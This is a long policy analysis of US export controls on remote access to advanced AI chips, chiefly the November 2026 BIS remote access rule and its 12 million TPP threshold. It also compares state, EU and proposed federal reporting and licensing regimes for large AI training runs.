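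American developers do not have to report their training runs to any federal agency. California requires some safety reports from them, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union (EU) requires notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the remote access rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden's term ended, BIS tried a much broader system by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). A buyer could still get about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license.

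According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule would also have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally have refused these licenses, except for exports to 18 places such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The rule put the threshold from Biden's order into federal regulations for licenses, though BIS never made it binding for reports. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

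BIS offered guidance in its place. A supplier or cloud provider might need a license if it knew that its chips would train models for a company from an embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also told exporters to examine data centers above 10 megawatts more closely. Ordinary commercial rentals continued as before. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of such chips. The article suggests that smugglers may have taken some of them on to China.

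BIS addressed remote access again in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. Nvidia's H200 is under the performance limit, but its successor, the B200, is well over it. To get a license, buyers must check their own customers' identities to prevent unauthorized remote access, a requirement BIS had failed to impose on American cloud providers. BIS also wants a list of remote end users.

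Two broader efforts have stalled. In mid-January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict access to chips through the cloud. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) called the majority overwhelming, but the bill has not become law. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft license rule for chips.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure whether a November 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy advanced chips without a license, but the guidance left open whether it could rent them. BIS answered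 that question in November 2026 with the remote access rule.

### What triggers the license

The remote access rule adds Section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the hardware is going to a data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million of "aggregate TPP", the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The requirement also covers related software and technology.

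A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua. For example, a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary is restricted, as is a German carmaker's subsidiary headquartered in China.

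The rule can apply to a data center in any foreign country, including an ally, but not to one in the United States. As National Law Review points out, the rule covers exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in an American data center have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 36,000 H100s in Virginia for three months, perhaps enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, without falling under the rule, though sanctions and the bans on helping foreign weapons programs would still apply.

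The remote access rule nearly reverses the coverage of the 2024 cloud proposal, which covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries. Under the rule, an American provider's subsidiary in Frankfurt must know who is using its chips, while its parent's US data centers are exempt. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centers operated by American companies.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

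For a single chip, TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the answer is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758 chips. National Law Review calculated the equivalent for other hardware.

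| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year without a license. Four or five racks fit in a small room. The 758 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the roughly 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to begin applying more scrutiny.

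The cluster threshold in Biden's order was 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second,

which is about 1/133 of that. Chips at the license line would need

10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.33 × 10⁸ seconds,

or 4.2 years, to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a reportable training run, even at their peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, a realistic rate, they would take more than ten years.

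The two thresholds are far apart because they have different purposes. The 2024 proposals were meant to identify the few developers of frontier models, and the remote access rule is meant to stop restricted companies from renting what they may not buy. A customer with just enough computing power to need a license could not train a leading model in a useful amount of time, but it could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 12 days at 40 percent of peak performance. It could also fine-tune a downloadable model or distill a larger one, which a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover.

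The rule's threshold depends on how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though the second company can perform more than 200 times as many operations. Operators can easily check whether a customer exceeds the threshold because they know how many chips they have rented out and do not have to estimate utilization.

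### Linked data centers and customers' customers

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition of these as centers whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole." The link can be digital, without a dedicated cable. Most large cloud providers run their sites roughly this way, so a provider may have to treat all its foreign data centers as one.

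It is less clear whether an operator must add up the chips of different restricted customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the question as open. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building would have 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. The rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which favors adding them up, and a careful operator would do so. A new customer with 50 chips could then push the operator over the threshold.

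The rule also covers indirect use. BIS explains in the preamble that a data center provides computing power "for" a restricted company if its customer is training a model for that company, taking part in such training, or supplying models to it. The rule therefore applies to a data center in Norway that rents 1,000 H100s to a French developer building a model for a client in Shanghai.

The third case, supplying models, is the most troublesome. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 chips from an operator in Norway for its own research and also sells access to a finished model, which a Chinese airline uses to answer customers' emails. Read literally, the preamble covers this, and the operator would have to know about the airline. BIS may have had bulk supply in mind, but a minimum in the final rule would help. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite their contracts so that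 customers must disclose such sales.

| Customer and machines | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company with 1,000 H100s in Norway | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Chinese company with 600 of the 10,000 H100s in a Norwegian data center | 9.5 million | No, if no other restricted customers take the total over the line |
| Chinese company with 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a Norwegian data center | 9.5 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of a 2023 control |
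| French company with 1,000 H100s in Norway, training a model for a Chinese client | 15.8 million | Yes |
| French company with 36,000 H100s in Norway, for its own use | 570 million | No |
| Chinese company with 36,000 H100s in Virginia | 570 million | No |

The third row depends on an older control, Section 744.23, which requires a license for exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this has always included exports to a data center where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the total computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's claim that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS gives no minimum size for this test, so a Chinese customer using 60 chips in a 100-chip data center might count. Steptoe sees a risk for anyone who rents out bare-metal servers.

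### What suppliers and operators have to find out

BIS uses the same definition of "knowledge" that it proposed for cloud providers in 2024, so a supplier that is aware of a high probability of prohibited use counts as knowing about it. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must be able to produce information on how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

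These checks cover more companies than the license trigger, which depends on headquarters location. A company based in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in Beijing might have no ultimate parent company in China, but it would still show up in the checks. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger as including companies that persons in the restricted countries own or control, while the other firms describe it only by headquarters. A supplier cannot safely rely on the narrower, headquarters-only reading until BIS settles the point.

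The duties continue after the sale. A supplier that ships without a license must notify the recipient in writing, and keep a record of the notice, that the recipient will need BIS's permission if it later sells restricted companies more than 12 million TPP and that it must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. If the data center later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though the chips don't move and the operator stays the same. The operator then needs the license, even if it bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

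Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that foreign manufacturers, such as a server maker in Taiwan that installs Nvidia chips, cannot use the usual export-rule allowance for products with a small enough share of American parts if they have reason to know where the products are going. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a license, regardless of what the company knew. No standing license exceptions apply, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

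Compared with BIS's 2024 plan, this puts the burden on fewer but larger accounts. The cloud customer rule would have made providers identify every foreign customer, even a student renting one server. An operator outside the United States can now ignore most small accounts, as long as it is sure the restricted ones don't add up to 758 H100s. However, BIS gets no regular reports on what customers are training and will learn about it from license applications and investigations.

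### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center may provide any amount of computing power to a restricted company that uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on what users have done or bought. Online shops and social networks run such systems at very large scale, and BIS presumably did not want to block a Chinese retailer's product recommendations.

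Anyone who relies on the exemption must report to BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives, and the checks the supplier has done. BIS has put filing instructions on its website.

The exemption excludes any system that creates text, images, audio, video or software, or contains a model that can. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) interprets the exemption as excluding generative systems even when they also make recommendations. A shop whose recommender uses a language model to write one-line product descriptions would lose the exemption.

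It will also be hard to enforce. An operator can probably tell from power draw and network traffic whether its chips are training something, but not whether it is, for example, a recommender system. The operator would have to rely on what the customer says or look at the customer's code.

### Existing customers, and the deadline in February

BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centers that were already providing "a significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, if they want to continue.

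They must have the license by then, and an application is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and WilmerHale both complain that the rule does not define "significant". Steptoe takes it to mean 12 million TPP, the obvious reading, since BIS uses similar words for the threshold elsewhere. The rule is just as vague about the consequence of missing the deadline. It warns of "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would stop the data center from getting more chips, but WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the operator would be breaking.

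BIS also wants companies that broke the 2023 control, as BIS now interprets it, to report themselves through its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. An operator in Malaysia that rented most of a building to a Chinese company in 2024, after its lawyers advised that renting was legal, has to decide whether to disclose the rental as a violation.

The public may comment on the rule while it is in force. Most of the law firms give 18 January 2027 as the last day to comment. National Law Review gives 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday.

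### Five more countries, and a monthly report

The rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the chips and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which a license is still required. BIS sees a higher than normal risk there that someone will divert the chips to China. When deciding license applications, it will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

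BIS also warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from their countries, requiring more licenses, or downgrading their standing under American export rules. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, with exemptions for preapproved companies.

Shipments to the five countries need no license if the recipient is American, meaning that its headquarters or those of its ultimate parent are in the United States. The supplier must instead report to BIS every month. Greenberg Traurig lists the contents:

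- each party to the deal, its role, and its parent companies' headquarters;
- the final destination and any end users other than the recipient;
- each product's name, export classification, TPP and quantity;
- the date of each shipment or transfer.

These reports resemble the cluster reports in section 4.2 of Biden's order, which asked for the location and total computing power of large clusters. BIS can now see each month how much computing power an American cloud company is adding in Malaysia, but it has no comparable source for Ohio, where the developer and cluster rule would have applied. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Trump recently commented on restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

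### May BIS regulate a computing service?

The remote access rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology and their transfer within foreign countries. A customer who rents a chip receives none of these, because the chip stays where it is and the customer gets only the results of the calculation.

BIS itself used to take the view, quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Cloud companies relied on it for years. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, whose sponsors in Congress presented it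 as an expansion of the agency's powers. BIS then issued the interim final rule without waiting for Congress to act on the bill, which raises the question of whether it already had the authority to do so.

BIS seems to have regulated the hardware instead of the service. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. For example, a supplier may not ship a pump it knows is going to a foreign nuclear weapons program. Requiring a license for chips that the supplier knows will serve Chinese customers is the same kind of control. On this view, the 2009 opinion still stands, because a provider that uses uncontrolled chips can rent them to anyone.

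That works well for new shipments but less well for chips that a data center lawfully imported years ago. BIS's regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in the item's end use or end user, so the argument depends on whether a new customer changes the end use. If the end use is running a commercial cloud service, signing a Chinese customer doesn't change it. If the end use is whatever the chips calculate, it changes with every customer, and an operator could hardly know from day to day what it was allowed to do. The 12 million TPP threshold makes the second reading workable, but BIS chose that number itself, and it does not appear in the statute.

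The claim about 2023 is the weakest part. BIS had told the public in its opinions that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and courts are reluctant to let agencies punish people for following official advice. BIS could reply that the opinions dealt with the service and the 2023 control dealt with the export, but a company could not easily have guessed that.

A court may not decide any of this. The *Loper Bright* decision would help a challenger, but Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary procedures for challenging regulations, so a company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether. A cloud company that depends on BIS for licenses also has good reason not to sue it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question for future cases if the next Congress passed it.

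### What American developers have to report

At the federal level, an American company can train a model of any size without telling anyone. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before release. Under that process, the government learns of a model only when it is nearly finished, whereas BIS's 2024 proposal would normally have given it notice of the training run.

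In October 2026 the White House demanded that developers report incidents, but it is unclear whether they are legally required to comply. The statute most likely to support the demand is the Defense Production Act, but the government's power to demand information under it lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Without a formal demand under that law or another, a company that refused would probably face no penalty, though it would risk displeasing a government that also buys its products and licenses its exports.

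States have written binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training, so developers cannot argue, as they could have under BIS's draft, that each is a separate run.

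Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state can fine these larger companies up to $1 million per violation.

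New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers on much the same terms but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier AI.

None of this replaces the quarterly notice that BIS proposed. California officials learn when something has gone wrong, and the public learns what a company promises to do, but no state official is told before a large training run starts or gets confidential answers about how well the company protects its model weights. The state laws do have one advantage over the federal program, which is that a legislature passed them, so a new governor cannot revoke them on the first day in office.

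### The European notice

Of the rules now in force, the closest to BIS's developer rule is in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan such runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before training begins.

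The duty applies to any company that offers the model in the EU, including American developers. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models covered by the duty and two covered by the American thresholds. Developers of the covered models must test them for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

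A company that trains a model for its own use and never offers it in Europe may not have to notify the European Commission. The European requirement also does not apply to cloud providers. If a French company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on machines in Ohio and sold it in France, the company would have to notify the Commission, but its American cloud provider would not have to notify anyone.

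The table shows who must report to whom, or get a license, as of early December 2026. The export penalties are the maximums under the Export Control Reform Act.

| Who | What they must do | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of chips to a data center outside the US | Get a license from BIS | Over 12 million TPP for restricted companies | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater; for willful violations, $1 million and 20 years in prison |
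| Operator of a data center outside the US | Get a license from BIS, by 17 February 2027 for existing customers | Same | Same, and possible "future export restrictions" |
| Anyone using the recommender exemption | Report to BIS | Same | Same as for suppliers |
| Supplier of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a license from BIS, or report monthly if the recipient is American | Any covered chip | Same as for suppliers |
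| American cloud provider whose foreign customer trains a model in the US | Nothing | None | None |
| Owner of a large cluster in the US | Nothing | None | None |
| American developer, under federal law | Nothing; may offer access before release | None | None |
| Developer under California law | Report incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Over 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation, for companies with revenue above $500 million |
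| Large developer under New York law, from 1 January 2027 | Report incidents to the state within 72 hours | Over 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developer offering a model in the EU | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Over 10²⁵ operations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

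## What do the rules teach about licensing large training runs?

A reporting rule requires a company to tell the government about a planned training run, while a licensing rule lets the government refuse it. Under the developer and cluster rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024, a company planning a run for September would have notified BIS in April, answered its questions, and started on schedule whatever BIS thought of the answers. Under a licensing rule, training would have been illegal until BIS approved it. The difference matters most when the agency does nothing, because a company that had filed a report could still start training, while one that had applied for a license would have to keep waiting.

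*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) describes registration as close to ticking a box. Registration lets officials monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong. A license permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and an agency normally grants one only after a substantial review. The names don't always match these definitions. Companies "register" pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs the costs and benefits of a pesticide's use before approving it.

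### Reports as the first step

Three months before Biden's order, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments should begin by finding out who was training the largest models. Officials then knew only what companies chose to tell them. Under their proposal, developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would have had to give the registry a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. They would have kept the models and the data. Registration would have imposed no safety requirements, but Hadfield and colleagues called it "an important foundational step" toward licensing where governments later saw a need for it.

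The argument for requiring reports before licenses is persuasive because a licensing agency needs to know who owns clusters large enough for a big run, how many runs to expect in a year, how long they take and how developers usually protect their model weights. Otherwise it cannot recognize an unusual application or work out how many reviewers to hire. BIS's 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds would have been a poor basis for setting up a licensing office. An agency could also collect reports while it prepared to issue licenses. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of Guha and colleagues' article, estimates that creating a licensing agency with clear standards would take months, if not years.

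The registry proposal from Hadfield and colleagues goes further than reporting. It would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and deceptive developers would lose their registration. Customers would then ask for proof of registration, so a developer could hardly skip registering without being noticed. But an official who can remove a model from the registry can also take it off the market. Commerce's 2024 proposals gave it no such power. They would have punished a missing report with fines or prison but left the model legal.

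Hadfield later worked out the idea in more detail with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues in *AI Model Registries*, which proposes that developers report before releasing a model to the public. That is simpler than BIS's quarterly notice, but officials would learn nothing about a model that a company trained and kept for itself.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) also wanted governments to gather information first, through required reports, audits and whistleblower protections. They thought licenses were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks warranted.

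Licensing could apply to a model's deployment or to its development. A deployment license would resemble drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that the finished model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development license would come earlier. The argument for it is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a model can already do harm while companies test and use it internally. To get one, a developer might have to secure its model weights, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

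A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a development license would really be a judgment about the developer. There is precedent for this in the rules for American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, which must register with the government, let it screen people for security risks, follow handling rules and accept inspections. BIS's questions covered much the same ground in four subjects, including the protection of weights and the results of red-team tests. The answers would have helped in deciding what a development license should require.

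Licensing also had industry support in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, endorsed it before the Senate.

### Permission by another name

Critics fear that reporting rules turn into permission systems. Guha and colleagues note that many registration schemes require government approval, and that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to follow that it works like a ban.

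The reports that Biden ordered did not lead to licensing of training runs in the fifteen months before Trump revoked the order, and Commerce never had the power to refuse a run. But BIS did reuse the reporting threshold for export licensing. It proposed 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting a training run in September 2024, and four months later it used the same number in the AI Diffusion Rule to decide which model weights needed an export license. The reporting rule was still a draft, so BIS moved to license exports of weights without the information that the reports were supposed to provide first.

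The events of 2026 give the critics more support. Trump's June order on advanced AI asks developers to share new models with government testers. According to a Hoover Institution paper by Koonin, the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But officials kept the details of the process private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called it a "de facto licensing regime". A developer that sells to the government and needs its export licenses may not feel free to decline the request to share its models.

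It is hard to say whether Thierer was right, because outsiders could not read the rules. People who want stricter regulation also objected to the secrecy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organizations on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By contrast, anyone could read BIS's two proposals, and companies could point out where the preamble and the regulatory text conflicted.

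### Large companies and unread files

Guha and colleagues also warn that heavy registration duties favor large companies, which can afford the staff to comply. This objection is weak against BIS's developer reports, because only companies able to pay for a very large run or cluster would have had to file them. It is stronger against the cloud customer rule, whose identity checks would have applied to resellers of any size.

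The worry that agencies will collect data they cannot use is harder to dismiss. Guha and colleagues think registration helps most when officials need the information to make a decision. Commerce had not decided what it would do about a training run that looked dangerous, and it has published nothing from its January 2024 survey.

Agencies may also lack the people to understand what they receive. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. Agencies often fail to check what companies file. In a sample of clinical trials that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55 percent had broken the federal rules on reporting results. Late reports can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. But Guha and colleagues point to evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Companies may keep better records when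 they know the government might look at them.

### What banks report, and what it costs

The largest American reporting system of this kind is in banking. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, report cash transactions above $10,000, and file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime. They send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

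FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions. Police and regulators searched the database 63.9 million times. Of the criminal investigations the IRS opened that year, 88.6 percent had a report connected with the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with one. The reports seem to help investigators mostly with people they already suspect. In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of respondents considered the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that too few people answered for the result to be reliable.

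FinCEN gives no total for what this costs the banks. Dividing the industry's $40.7 billion estimate for fighting financial crime in 2022 by that year's 4.3 million suspicious activity reports gives about $9,500 a report. That overstates the cost of writing one, since most of the money probably goes to checking customers who never do anything suspicious. FinCEN has claimed $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

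The cloud identity checks would have had the same weakness, because providers would have checked every foreign customer to find the few of concern. The AI reports would be few enough to avoid this problem. If fifteen companies each sent four notices a year, one official could read all 60.

| | Bank reports | Export licenses | AI developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Fiscal 2025 | Calendar 2025 | BIS's estimate of September 2024 |
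| Volume | 26.3 million suspicious activity and cash reports | About 30,500 applications | At most 60 notices a year, plus answers to questions |
| Who files | About 335,000 institutions and others, counting all types of report | Exporters | 0 to 15 companies |
| Burden | $40.7 billion in 2022, by an industry estimate that covers all financial-crime compliance | An average wait of 62 days | 5,000 hours a year in total |
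| Can the government say no? | No | Yes | No |

One feature of the banking system would suit cloud computing. Investigators can ask thousands of banks at once whether a suspect has an account. FinCEN passed on 1,065 such requests in 2025, covering 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 positive answers. BIS could similarly have asked every large cloud provider whether a named company was renting chips.

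Second, the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Cloud providers would need similar permission in order to notice a customer who had split one training run among several of them. At present, they would have to worry about antitrust law if they shared such information.

### How long a license takes

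BIS already licenses exports. When a company applies, BIS may refer the case to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a higher one. The law sets a benchmark of 90 days for the whole process. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the clock can stop while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

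In fiscal 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed nearly 38,000 applications, taking an average of 38 days each, and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In calendar 2025, it processed about 30,500, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*.

In a July 2026 letter to BIS, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers blamed the delays on the agency's current leadership and noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. These factors cannot fully explain the delays, because the average was already 60 days in 2024, before the administration changed.

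But an average of finished cases leaves out the ones still waiting. Exporters told the US-China Business Council that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30 percent of them thought BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other agencies involved (US-China Business Council, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, 2026). The Council's members want faster licenses, so they have a reason to stress the worst cases. Chip companies may well wait longer than others. Their trade association reported an average wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan.

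Staffing is also a concern. BIS had 585 positions in fiscal 2024, after adding 182, but it could not show the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, how it had decided how many to request (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025)). A bill before Congress would require the Commerce Department to report on license processing every quarter.

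Suppose that a developer had rented 32,500 H100 chips for a 90-day run and then had to wait the average 62 days for a license. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost

32,500 × 24 × 62 × $1.80 ≈ $87 million,

compared with $126 million for the run itself. Few developers would leave the chips idle, since they could run experiments or serve customers in the meantime, and one that applied three months ahead would lose little. BIS's quarterly notices already assumed that companies planned that far in advance. A wait of a year would be a different matter, because the developer's competitors would have released better models by then.

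An agency could handle the number of license applications. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 235 models above 10²⁶ operations, less than 1 percent of the export applications BIS handled in 2025. Deciding whether to grant each license would be much harder. Guha and colleagues compare these decisions with crash tests, which work because engineers know what road accidents look like. A general-purpose model has no single use to test for. Developers also keep updating models after release, so an agency would have to decide which updates needed a new license.

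### Developer, cluster owner or cloud provider

The developer knows the most, including why it is training a model and how the model did on tests, but its account also most needs checking. A cloud provider knows how many chips are in use and for how long, and can probably tell that they are training something. The owner of a cluster knows where the machines are, which is useful mainly for finding the developer and the cloud provider.

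BIS's proposals used all three separately, so BIS would rarely have received two independent accounts of the same run. A better rule would have asked for both a long report from the developer and a few lines from the provider giving the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. The provider's part would take almost no work, since the information is on the bill.

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, proposed putting more of the duty on data centers. The government would track those able to train frontier models efficiently and require their operators to check large customers (CNAS 2023). This would cover foreign developers using American machines, but the operators could not report what a model can do.

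### Keeping the threshold current

The threshold for reporting cash transactions at banks is still $10,000, as it was in 1985, although the money is worth far less, and banks now file more than 21 million reports a year. A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations would likewise cover more training runs as computing gets cheaper.

Guha and colleagues also expect companies to design around any threshold. When the United States banned exports of its most powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower version that fell just below the limit.

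Commerce could have changed its AI thresholds under Biden's order, but it never published the ones that would have determined which foreign customers' models counted. A law could require the agency to review the threshold every year and keep the old one in force if the agency did not act. An outdated threshold in a reporting rule leads to unnecessary forms or a few missed models. The case for frequent review is stronger for a license rule, because an outdated threshold makes companies wait for permission they should not need.

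### Foreign and domestic customers

The cloud rule was more complicated than it had to be because it treated foreign customers differently, so providers first had to work out who was American. Under the order's interim test, a foreign customer could have avoided a report that an American had to file for an identical run.

A reporting rule could cover every customer who rents enough chips for a very large run, just as banks report large cash deposits whoever makes them. It would affect few people, and providers would not have to guess anyone's nationality. It would need a new law, though, because the emergency powers that Commerce relied on cover only property in which a foreigner has an interest. There is still a reason to treat some customers differently in licensing. The remote access rule requires a license only for restricted companies, and few people would want an American university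 to go through the same review.

### Finding a false or missing report

BIS's developer rule did not provide for inspections, outside audits or a channel for employees to report their company. BIS could ask follow-up questions only of companies that had sent a notice. The maximum fine for ignoring a demand was $10,000, less than 0.01 percent of the cost of a $126 million run. The possible penalty of a year in prison would have worried executives more, but only if they thought a violation would be discovered.

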